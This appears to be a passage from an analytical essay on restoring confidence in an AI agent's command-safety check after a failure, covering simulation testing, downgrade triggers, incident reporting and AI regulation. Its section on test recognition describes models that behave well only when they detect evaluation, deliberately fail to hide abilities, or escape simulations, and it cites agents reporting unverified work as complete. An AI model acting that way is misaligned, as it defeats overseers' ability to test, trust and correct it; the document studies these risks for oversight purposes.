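In the second stage, the company takes every destructive command that the agent issues or proposes and runs it on a copy of the servers. Engineers see whether the command destroys anything important and compare that result with the check's verdict. All ten dangerous commands a day therefore count as real demands on the check, including those that never reach a real server. The stage in which the agent acts alone on a tenth of the servers lasts four weeks and brings only about 28 dangerous commands, so it tests the staff and the installation more than the check.

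The simulation needs more work than its place in the table suggests. About 1 in 500 of the agent's destructive commands is dangerous, so the agent would have to issue roughly two million destructive commands to produce 3,967 dangerous ones. Twenty copies of the agent, each working at the usual pace on copied servers, would take about 20 days to do this. Engineers could write the dangerous commands by hand much faster, but then they would again be testing only what they had thought of.

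Every simulation leaves something out. Barrett and colleagues argue in their work on understanding in AI safety decisions that people who rely on a model or a simplification should show that it is "true enough" for the decision at hand. For the command check, the company would have to show at least the following:

- The simulated tasks lead to the same kinds of dangerous command as real work, in about the same proportions.
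- The commands reach version 5 through the same software and with the same settings as in service.
- Somebody decides which commands are dangerous by looking at their effect on the copied servers. If the check's own rules decide, the test will miss whatever the check misses.
- The commands really differ. If the agent produces a hundred renamed versions of each of 40 commands, the test may be worth little more than 40 demands.

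The company can also test the simulation by running the old check, version 3, in it. Version 3 failed once in 1,398 dangerous commands in service, so it should fail about three times in 3,967 simulated ones. If that rate is right, the chance of no failures is only about 6%, so a perfect score would suggest that the simulation still lacks the kind of command that caused the failure in service. One failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate, so two failures or six would not be a concern.

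Some real commands will be of kinds that nobody has yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate of their share is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of commands. If 14 kinds appeared once among the 1,398 dangerous commands in service, about 1% of future dangerous commands will be of new kinds, which is ten times the failure rate the company wants to claim. A simulation copied from the log would contain none of these new kinds, which is another reason to let the agent work on new tasks.

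The 635 real demands are a partial check on the simulation. If version 5 misses 1 in 100 real dangerous commands, it has only a 0.2% chance of blocking all 635, so the real demands would almost certainly reveal a problem that large, even if the simulation didn't. If it misses 1 in 500, that chance is 28%, so they could easily fail to reveal the problem.

Another advantage of the plan is that the real demands support the claim in two ways. If the old record still counts after the repair, 635 more clean demands restore 99% confidence. If the old record doesn't count but the simulation is sound, the 635 real and 3,967 simulated demands form a new test of 4,602. The company would lose the statistical case entirely only if it were wrong about both the old record and the simulation.

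### Systems that recognise tests

One objection to any plan like this is that a system that can recognise a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards, so no finite amount of testing should restore trust in it. Some evidence supports this concern. Schoen, of the evaluator Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, write that current models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

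Test results can overstate how reliable a check is if it recognises the tests. Suppose a check built on a language model blocks every dangerous command when it recognises a test, but misses 1 in 100 when it doesn't. Repeating tests that it recognises would never reveal those misses.

| Share of test commands that the check recognises | Commands it treats as real, out of 4,602 | Chance that it passes the test |
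|---|---|---|
| None | 4,602 | Practically zero |
| 90% | About 460 | 1% |
| 99% | About 46 | 63% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

If the check recognises at most 90% of the test commands, the company can compensate by making the test ten times as long. If it recognises all of them, a longer test doesn't help, and the objection is correct. The company therefore needs evidence of how often the check recognises test commands, and adding more tests can't provide it.

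A system that recognizes a test may also behave worse than it would in service, because it thinks nothing is real. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the company had told its models that they were in a simulation, and the models gained access to real systems. Some failures in a simulation may therefore exaggerate the danger, though the company would be unwise to assume this about any particular failure.

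Much of the system under test may be unable to tell a simulation from real use. A check made of hand-written rules, for example, gives the same verdict on the same command in either setting. But if the agent suspects a simulation, it may send fewer or milder dangerous commands, which would make the test easier for the check to pass. This is another reason the company should compare the simulated commands with the real ones.

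Engineers can also make tests harder to recognise. When the company runs the agent's real commands on a copy, the check receives the same text as in ordinary service and has no sign that this is a trial. Engineers can mix real and simulated commands and ask the model to sort them. If it succeeds, the simulation needs to improve. If it fails, that is only mildly reassuring, because a model could fail on purpose to hide the ability. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that researchers can still study this kind of reasoning directly in current models, but that this may not last.

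Neither reply fully answers the objection for a system that may be hiding what it would do. The company should therefore look for evidence that does not depend on the system's good behaviour. It can check that the agent's account lacks permission to delete backups, and test this by trying to delete them from that account. If the account lacks permission, the agent cannot delete the backups whether or not it knows about the test. The company can then let the agent act alone where the backups could reverse the worst damage it could do, and keep requiring a person's approval for everything else.

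## Fixed triggers and case-by-case judgement

The restoration plan takes about fifteen weeks, so there is time to debate every stage. On the afternoon of the failure, the company had a few hours and did not know the cause. It removed the agent's destructive commands, but another manager might have left the agent running until the engineers reported. The company can either judge each failure as it happens or set a fixed trigger beforehand, such as a rule that the agent loses its destructive commands whenever the check lets a dangerous one through.

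Airlines and offshore oil companies have worked with numerical triggers for years. Their rules are less automatic than they look.

### Engine shutdowns over the ocean

A twin-engine airliner that loses one engine over the Atlantic has to reach an airport on the other. US rules require such aircraft to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at single-engine speed, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves longer diversions. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) sets out the conditions for approval. Approvals come in steps, like permission tiers, and depend heavily on how often the engines shut down in flight.

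Airlines traditionally qualified for each approval by gaining operating experience. FAA's *AC 120-42B* (2008) describes twelve months' experience with the aircraft and engine before 120-minute approval, then twelve months of 120-minute operations before 180-minute approval. Most later approvals came through a faster route that does not require this experience.

After approval, one set of limits applies to the engine's record across all airlines, and another applies to a single airline's fleet. The table leaves out a special allowance for the North Pacific.

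| Longest approved diversion | Limit for the world fleet, shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's own rate that triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, falling to 0.02 once all airlines have made the required corrections | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* (2008) requires an airline to review its operations for common causes and systemic errors if its engine shutdown rate, averaged over twelve months, exceeds its threshold. The airline must report within 30 days. The review duty was still in the text that CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations, checked in February 2026. The FAA states that it will not revoke an approval solely because of a high shutdown rate. If it finds a common cause or a systemic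 problem, it may shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline has corrected the problem.

The airline must also investigate every shutdown, whatever the overall rate. So the threshold only determines when somebody has to look for a pattern, and people decide what to do about it.

The FAA had a good reason not to make revocation automatic, since an automatic rule would mostly punish airlines for being small. An airline with two such aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, accumulates 16,000 engine-hours, so one shutdown puts its rate at 0.0625 per 1,000, above every threshold in the table. Even if its engines' true rate is 0.02, it has a 27% chance of at least one shutdown in a year. An airline with fifty of the same aircraft and the same true rate would exceed the 0.03 threshold in only about 6% of years.

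### Hidden failures in offshore safety equipment

An emergency valve on an oil platform can stick without anyone noticing until the next test. If hidden failures arise at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test every τ hours, a failure goes undetected for half a test interval on average. The valve's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is therefore about λτ/2. If λ turns out to be twice what the designers assumed, testing twice as often brings the pfd back to their original estimate.

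Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) wrote *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, to help operators apply IEC 61508. The guideline sets a rule for changing the test interval. The operator must halve the interval if the failure rate seen in service is more than twice the assumed rate and the whole 90% confidence interval lies above the assumed rate. The operator may consider doubling it if the failure rate is less than half the assumed rate and the whole confidence interval lies below the assumed rate. In one example, 800 smoke detectors were expected to have about 11 hidden failures in two years but had only 2, which is enough to justify testing half as often.

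The confidence condition makes the rule slow to respond when equipment fails more often than assumed. For example, 35 valves with an assumed rate of 2.9 failures per million hours should produce about 2.7 failures in three years. Six failures would be more than double that, but the lower end of the confidence interval would still be just below the assumed rate, so the rule requires seven. If the valves are as good as assumed, they have a 2% chance of reaching seven failures in three years. If they fail twice as often as assumed, the chance is still only 29%, so the rule would usually not be triggered in that time.

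Hauge and Lundteigen cover part of this gap with a second, much more sensitive trigger. Each type of equipment has a target number of failures per year, set at one for these valves. If failures exceed the target, Hauge and Lundteigen call for an analysis of the causes and measures to reduce future failures, without any test of confidence. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) updates the earlier edition and still presents methods for revising failure rates and test intervals.

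More frequent testing would not make the command check more reliable, because its failure was systematic. Hauge and Lundteigen likewise call for a root cause analysis instead of more tests when failures of similar components share an identifiable cause, such as a repeated calibration error.

### A trigger for the command check

To write its own trigger, the company needs something to count, a threshold, and an exposure over which to count it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) combines these into a safety indicator. For an aircraft that taxis itself, the indicator might be one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. The paper also defines indicators for individual safeguards, which give a warning before any aircraft leaves the runway.

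The natural exposure for the command check is 1,000 dangerous commands, or a hundred days. The table compares three thresholds for the earlier example's good check, which has a pfd of 1 in 2,000, and its bad check, which has a pfd of 1 in 200.

| Failures that trigger a restriction | Chance of restricting a good check within 100 days | Chance of restricting a bad check within 100 days |
|---|---|---|
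| 1 | 39% | 99% |
| 2 | 9% | 96% |
| 3 | 1% | 88% |

A threshold of two looks like the best compromise if a failure does little harm. But a bad check will let two dangerous commands through before the company restricts the agent. If either command might destroy the only copy of a database, the company should restrict the agent after one failure, even though this will often interrupt a good check.

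The company can also set an alarm on the safety case's assumption that about ten dangerous commands arrive each day. If the alarm goes off when more than 20 arrive in a day, and commands arrive independently, it will give a false alarm about once in 630 days. An agent that sends its commands in bursts would cause more false alarms. If the true rate doubles to 20, the alarm will go off on about 44% of days, so the engineers would normally learn of the change within a few days. Waiting until the count reaches a hundred would be far too late, because the company can tolerate only the failures that come with ten commands a day.

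Indicators also help detect what Denney and Pai call practical drift. Staff relax one safeguard to work faster, nothing bad happens, and they relax another. The absence of accidents hides the growing risk. An indicator that counts how often staff override the check would reveal the drift even if no data has been lost yet.

### Automatic demotion of AI agents

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that repairs faults in a large cloud provider's network. The system has five levels of autonomy, from advising to refining its own procedures. If the failure rate for one category of incident passes a threshold within a set period, the system automatically drops to a lower level for that category. If failures rise across all categories, it can fall back to only giving advice.

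Demotion by category limits the disruption, since a fault in handling routers need not stop the agents from repairing firewalls. It works less well while the cause is unknown. The failed synchronisation command could belong to "copying files", "deleting files" or "changing backups", and a company that picked the first would restrict the wrong work. Rare categories also have the same problem as the small airline. If an agent fails on 5% of incidents and the threshold is 10%, a category with five incidents has a 23% chance of crossing it, while a category with 200 incidents almost never will.

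Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help and that fewer than 5% of their repairs are unnecessary. These results are for the whole system. The paper gives no figure for the demotion threshold and does not test whether demotion prevents harm.

Any such rule also depends on a reliable count of failures. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 real sessions with coding agents and estimated that 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without an independent check of the last edit. The agents marked 322 tasks complete after editing, 186 of them with no verification in between. A trigger that relies on agents' own reports would have counted all 186 as successes.

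*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) deals with a different mistake, adding up several warning signs and intervening only if the total is high. Suppose the company gives "the check is switched off" a weight of 0.4 and "the backup is out of date" a weight of 0.3, and blocks a command when the total reaches 0.5. The agent may then delete files with the check switched off, as long as the backup is current. The paper proposes mandatory gates instead. If any gate fails, or its state is unknown, the agent may not act, however good everything else looks. One gate requires a qualified reviewer with time to review, and a missed deadline never counts as approval.

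Zabolotnii tested this on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to write a file. With its example weights, the scoring rule let through 56 of the 63 faults that should have blocked the action. But once Zabolotnii tuned the score with hindsight, it matched the gates on every case. The scoring rule and the gates always agree if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any one warning sign then blocks the action.

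The results were more sobering on another 124 cases, which a different company's model wrote without seeing the gates. The gates and the tuned score each let through 35 of 79 faults. No rule for combining warnings helps when nothing detects the fault, as with the synchronisation command. All the cases were synthetic, and Zabolotnii does not claim that they establish safety in real use.

Both of these schemes react to failures or warnings. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, would also reduce an agent's permission when the evidence supporting that permission stops applying. The owner first sets a ceiling on what the agent may do. The system records which evidence supports which claims, and under what conditions. If a condition fails, the system withdraws the claims that depend on it and recalculates the permission, which can later recover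 up to the ceiling. A trading agent tested in calm markets might have to ask for approval during a crash, even though the agent has not changed.

Shajari also addresses actions that are already waiting in a queue when a permission shrinks. Each permission has a version number, and the system rejects any action it approved under an older version. Without a rule like this, a deletion that the command check approved at 2 p.m. could still run at 4 p.m., an hour after the company withdrew the agent's permission to run destructive commands.

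The tests used one simulated trading system and confirmed that the software followed the rules in prepared scenarios, including the rules for reducing and restoring permissions and for rejecting outdated actions. They did not measure whether the scheme prevents harm. Like a dynamic safety case, the scheme covers only the conditions someone thought to measure.

Clymer and colleagues (2025) go further in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* and estimate the harm itself. Their hypothetical developer has testers try to get past an AI assistant's safeguards and measures how much effort this takes. It puts the result into a model of how many people would attempt misuse and how far the assistant would help them. By repeating the estimate during deployment, the developer can track the risk and tie its response to it. If someone publishes a trick that cuts the effort from weeks to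 an hour, the estimate rises at once, before any known misuse.

That is a much better trigger than a count of disasters. But the example doesn't show that a real developer would respond in time, and its estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about the people who might misuse the assistant.

### Judgement and the Boeing 737 MAX

Case-by-case judgement lets people consider facts that no rule anticipated, but it can go badly wrong when they have to judge before they understand the failure, as the 737 MAX shows. The aircraft had a new flight-control function, MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and originally relied on a single sensor. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

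The FAA did not ground the aircraft. In November it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the nose-down movement, while Boeing worked on new software. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that in December an FAA analysis put the risk at about 15 accidents over the fleet's full service life. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed all 157 people on board.

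If the risk of 15 accidents were spread evenly over 30 years, one would occur every two years on average, and the chance of at least one in the 19 weeks between the crashes would be 17%. The analysis implied a lower chance than that, because most of the eventual fleet had not been built yet. The second crash is therefore evidence that the estimate was too low, though an unlikely event can happen even when the estimate is sound.

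A stronger criticism is that the FAA made the estimate too early. Its engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. They began asking Boeing detailed questions in January 2019, a month after the risk analysis. The resulting report was still under management review when the second aircraft crashed.

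Investigators disagree about how much to blame the FAA's decisions. The House Transportation Committee titled its discussion of the risk analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety". The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's steps after the accidents followed its own risk assessment process, HSToday reports. Both can be right, because a regulator can correctly follow a poor process. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the inspector general also found that the guidance for these assessments was a decade old and that the FAA lacked numerical data on human behavior. The missing data mattered a lot because the interim plan relied on pilots to recover from the fault.

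The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, three days after the second crash and two days after China did. It had waited for more detailed data, which showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. Waiting would have been sensible if the aircraft had been grounded in the meantime.

A deadline would have suited the 737 MAX better than a rule that grounds any aircraft type after one crash, because many crashes have nothing to do with the design. The FAA could have let the aircraft fly for 30 days after the first crash, the time an airline gets to report on a high engine shutdown rate, and then grounded it in late November 2018 unless engineers could explain the failure and show that the interim measures worked.

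The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months. Airlines first had to install new software that makes MCAS compare two sensors, limits it to acting once each time it detects a problem, and ensures that pilots can always overcome it. They also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors, test-fly each aircraft and give pilots new training, including simulator sessions. These conditions removed the known cause instead of relying on pilots alone to handle it. Nobody could have demonstrated the new accident rate by flying, since that would have taken many years of service.

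### When a downgrade is worth its cost

A downgrade is worthwhile if the probability that the safety claim is false, multiplied by the added harm of continuing when it is false, exceeds the loss from downgrading. That loss includes any harm done by whatever replaces the system.

Suppose the company expects its investigation of the command check to take five days, in which 50 dangerous commands will arrive. It thinks the check is equally likely to be good (missing 1 in 2,000 dangerous commands) or bad (missing 1 in 200). Each missed command costs $100,000 on average. The expected harm over the five days is then $2,500 if the check is good and $25,000 if it is bad.

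The company could have its engineers do the destructive work by hand. This takes $5,000 worth of their time, and tired engineers also delete the wrong things. If they have a 5% chance of making one $100,000 mistake, the expected cost of this fallback is $10,000. A third option is to have a hurried reviewer approve commands, which costs $4,000 and catches half of what the check misses.

| Arrangement for five days | Expected cost if the check is good | Expected cost if the check is bad | Expected cost if both are equally likely |
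|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | $2,500 | $25,000 | $13,750 |
| A hurried reviewer approves commands | $5,250 | $16,500 | $10,875 |
| Engineers do the work by hand | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Continuing with a bad check adds $22,500 of harm, and half of that is $11,250. Moving to manual work has a lower net cost of $7,500, after subtracting the $2,500 of harm that even a good check would allow. The company should therefore take away the agent's destructive commands. If those are its only two options, it should do so whenever the probability of a bad check is above one in three. If the reviewer is also available, the agent should act alone when that probability is below about 24%, work with approval between 24% and 42%, and lose the commands above 42%.

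The answer depends heavily on the fallback. If the engineers are out of practice and have a 12% chance of a serious mistake, manual work costs $17,000, more than leaving the agent alone, and the reviewer is the best choice. A company that has relied on an agent for a year may have lost the staff who knew how to work without it, so the older way of working may be less safe than people tend to assume.

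The break-even probability for manual work falls as the stakes rise. If every mistake did twice as much harm, whether the agent or an engineer made it, the probability would fall from 33% to 22%. The length of the investigation hardly matters in this example, because a longer one raises both sides of the comparison in proportion. It matters more when switching over takes a fixed amount of effort, because a downgrade of only a few hours can then be wasteful.

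The obvious objection is that nobody knows these numbers on the day of a failure, and the person who estimates them often wants a particular answer. The company also bears the whole cost of the downgrade, while its customers may bear most of the harm, so the calculation has to count the customers' losses in full.

The company can reduce this problem by estimating the harm and testing the fallback before anything fails, and by writing down that it will restrict the agent if the chance of a bad check is above one in three. After a failure, the manager on duty then only has to estimate that chance. If the cause is unknown, the estimate will rarely be well below one in three, so the company may as well make the first restriction automatic and decide case by case what to do after that.

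### Penalties and reporting

Automatic rules may also discourage people from reporting failures that lead to a restriction. People may also dispute which failures count, as airlines did with the shutdown thresholds. The FAA notes that many comments on its draft rule tried to reduce the number of events that count or soften the consequences of exceeding the limit. Some people argued that a shutdown should not count if the pilot shut the engine off only briefly and it then ran normally for the rest of the flight, but the FAA decided to count such shutdowns.

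An unreported failure is more damaging than one people argue about openly, because it also makes the trigger less reliable. With the bad command check and the rule that restricts the agent after two failures in a hundred days, the trigger has a 94% chance of restricting the agent if staff report 90% of failures. If they start to fear the consequences and report only 30%, the chance drops to 44%.

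Aviation has tried to separate reporting from punishment. In the United States, pilots and others can report to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes their names from the reports, and the FAA generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

The clearest before-and-after figures come from Denmark, which introduced confidential and largely penalty-free reporting in 2001. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, reports that the Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The increase is far too large to be explained by flying becoming more dangerous, so the earlier count had clearly missed many incidents. Some of the increase may come from publicity and an easier procedure, and more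 reports do not by themselves make flying safer.

This evidence is about penalties for people, and temporarily restricting an agent does not have to penalize anyone. The company can block the agent from running destructive commands without blaming the engineer who reported the failure or the team that runs the agent. Similarly, under the aviation schemes, a pilot's protection from a fine doesn't stop the FAA from grounding an unsafe aircraft.

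The reply is only partly convincing, because the team still loses a useful tool for a week and may miss its targets. The company has to remove that penalty as well. It can lower the team's targets for the week, lend it an engineer, and promise to lift the restriction as soon as the evidence allows. It can also log the check's decisions automatically and compare them with what happened to the data, so that fewer reports depend on someone being willing to make them.

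The company can also make the penalty for hiding a failure greater than the penalty for reporting it. The US nuclear regulator leaves a plant in its best category if the operator found a moderately serious problem itself. The company could likewise restrict the agent for a few days when the agent's own team reports a failure, and for several weeks when somebody else discovers one that the team had kept quiet about. The longer restriction also gives the company time to check the record for other failures the team may have hidden, which it has to do before it can trust the failure count again.

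## Who can lower a level, and what the law requires

The people who know most about a failure, such as the team that runs the agent and the developer that sells the check, often lose most from a downgrade. Outsiders have less to lose, but they also know less about the failure and usually act later. The company can take away the agent's permission to act alone, while an assessor can only withdraw a finding.

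### Six possible deciders

| Decider | What it can see | What it can order or withdraw | Its interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The design, its own tests and the failures that customers report | A repair, or the sale of the check | A downgrade costs it sales |
| Deploying company | Its own logs and the damage | The agent's permissions, within minutes | It loses the agent's work, but its customers bear part of the harm |
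| Independent assessor | Whatever its contract gives it access to | Its own finding | It wants more contracts, but also a reputation for being right |
| Certification body | Documents and tests of the certified version | The certificate | The developer pays its fees |
| Regulator | Incident reports, and documents that it has the power to demand | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, where a law allows it | The public may blame it for a disaster or for a needless ban |
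| Court | The evidence that the parties produce | Damages, penalties or an injunction | Little, but it usually acts last |

Of the six, only the deploying company can act the same afternoon, but it may have too little data to judge the check itself. Suppose 20 companies use the check, and each has sent it 1,000 dangerous commands and seen two failures. A check that only just meets the claim of 1 failure in 1,000 would fail two or more times in about a quarter of such samples, so no single company has much reason for alarm. Together, though, the companies have seen 40 failures, when about 20 would be expected at the claimed rate. A check that only just meets the claim would produce 40 or more failures in only about one in 19,000 samples of that combined size.

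Only the developer can add up those failures, and it has a commercial reason not to publish the total. A customer can use its contract to require the developer to tell every customer about each confirmed dangerous failure within a day, including the version of the check and the number of dangerous commands involved.

### European duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing or critical infrastructure (Annex III), and others are part of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I). An ordinary company's operations agent would probably fall outside both groups. But if a company runs critical digital infrastructure, the command check might count as a safety component and therefore as high-risk.

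The developer has the main duty to act. Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider with "reason to consider" that its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities and any body that certified the system.

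The provider's duty to act can arise before a breach of the Act is proven. But the duty applies only to breaches, and one failure of a check that was never guaranteed to be perfect may not be one. The words "as appropriate" also leave the first choice of remedy to the provider, which is the one that loses sales.

Article 26 places a more direct duty on the deploying company, which must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents such a risk. This is the closest the Act comes to the rule of restricting first and investigating afterwards.

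Certificates follow the opposite order. A notified body is a private or public organisation that a member state has authorised to certify systems. If it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, the European Commission's *Article 44* requires it to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons, act proportionately and offer an appeal. The certificate can stay valid until the deadline passes, even though the body has already found a fault. This delay is reasonable for a missing document, but it would be a poor rule for a command check that is still letting dangerous commands through.

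Few AI systems will have such a certificate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, currently lists codes for only biometric systems among the stand-alone uses in Annex III. For products, certificates depend on the law that governs each product.

Providers have a separate duty to report serious incidents. *Article 73*, as reproduced on the website of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives the provider at most 15 days to report after anyone responsible becomes aware of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

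Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. If the rule applied to the command check, the developer should save an untouched copy of version 3 before anyone experiments with it. Restricting the agent's permissions would not raise this problem, because it leaves the check unchanged.

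### What the 2026 amendment postponed

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The amendment postponed the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, including Articles 20 and 26, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Union's stated reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

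It did not postpone Articles 44 and 73. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113* page, every provision without its own start date has applied since 2 August 2026. But a company can rely on very little in either article today. Under Article 44, a notified body can't find a breach of requirements that do not yet apply, and Article 73 concerns providers of high-risk systems, a category whose definition has also been postponed.

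High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Adding one rule to an old check probably changes little, but replacing the check's language model could count as a significant change and make the whole Act apply to that system. Developers may therefore have an incentive to avoid the more thorough repair.

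### European duties for the most capable models

The rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, are already in force. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and mitigate those risks. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties apply from August 2025 and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

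A voluntary code of practice, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, fills in the details. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a company to justify in a "model report" why its model's risks are acceptable and to list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Those conditions could work much like the fixed triggers that the company in the example writes for its check.

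If the justification has been "materially undermined", the company must update the report and repeat the full risk assessment. The code gives serious incidents and near misses as examples of grounds, including those that involve a similar model, so a near miss at one developer can require another to reassess its own model. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add protections and assess the risk again before proceeding.

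The company has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update. Once it has approved the update internally, it has five business days to send it to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. But if the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change.

Incident reports have firmer deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for serious harm to property. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, so a developer with poor detection can report later than one that finds the breach quickly. OpenAI discovered the breach at Hugging Face eight days after it began, and a report on a breach like that would be due within 13 days of the start.

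The European Commission can go further than the code. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Act allows fines for ignoring such a request. To ask for new protections, the Commission first needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU. Because it has to wait for that evaluation, the Commission will not be the first to respond to a failure.

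The July amendment also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as an agent sold by the company that developed its model. The office can order a company to comply and impose daily penalties if the company does not. It must send preliminary findings before it finds a breach. It will have little to enforce for high-risk systems until the postponed rules start.

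### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

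The definition leaves out most failed safeguards. It covers death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It requires no harm only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Erasing a customer's database would not qualify, and neither would most near misses.

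SB 53 imposes no general duty to restrict a model after a safeguard fails. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer promises in its framework to withdraw an inadequately protected model, that promise is therefore enforceable. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

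The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that keeps advertising a safeguard after learning that it failed may break this rule even if it doesn't have to report the failure. The rule could matter more for downgrades than the reporting duty, because it pressures the developer to lower its public claim as soon as it learns of the failure.

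New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was the rule closest to a compulsory downgrade, but the amendments Hochul negotiated removed it and brought the act close to SB 53.

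| Rule | Report | Reassess | Restrict or withdraw | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 (providers) | Yes, if there is a risk | Yes, if there is a risk | Yes, or repair | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 (deployers) | Yes | No | Yes, suspend use | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 44 (certificates) | Yes, by the notified body | Yes | The certificate only, unless the provider repairs in time | Applies on paper |
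| AI Act, Article 73 (incidents) | Within 2 to 15 days | Yes | Corrective action of some kind | Applies on paper |
| EU code of practice | Within 2 to 15 days | Yes | "As necessary" | Applies to signatories |
| SB 53 | Within 15 days or 24 hours | If the developer's framework requires it | If the developer's framework requires it | In force |
| RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | If the developer's framework requires it | If the developer's framework requires it | Starts 1 January 2027 |

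### What the companies have promised

The state laws rely on the developers' own frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks matters. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the main safety policies as of November 2025. The table compares what each policy requires if a safeguard proves inadequate after release, and adds a later version of Anthropic's policy. Companies revise these policies often, so each row applies only to the version it names.

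| Policy | What must happen | By when | Who can decide otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | Interim measures that give the same assurance, or else "de-deploy the model" and use a less capable one | Promptly, with no number of days | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether interim measures are enough |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The policy recommends a strong argument that the risk is contained, but Anthropic does not promise to follow this alone | The recommendation sets no binding date | Anthropic |
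| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, urgently if a severe risk develops fast | No fixed date | Company leadership, whose role includes "accepting any residual risks"; the board can reverse its decision |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | The company may revise its safety case and update the safeguards | No fixed date | The company's own governance bodies |

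Anthropic's old policy came closest to setting a real trigger for a downgrade. It dealt with models that needed protections the company could not put in place immediately, but a model whose protection has just failed fits that description well enough. The current version gives Anthropic more discretion in each case, including to keep a model running.

None of the four sets a deadline in days or requires an outsider's consent before leadership accepts the risk. Adding a deadline of the kind that would have suited the 737 MAX would be an easy improvement, and a week might be long enough.

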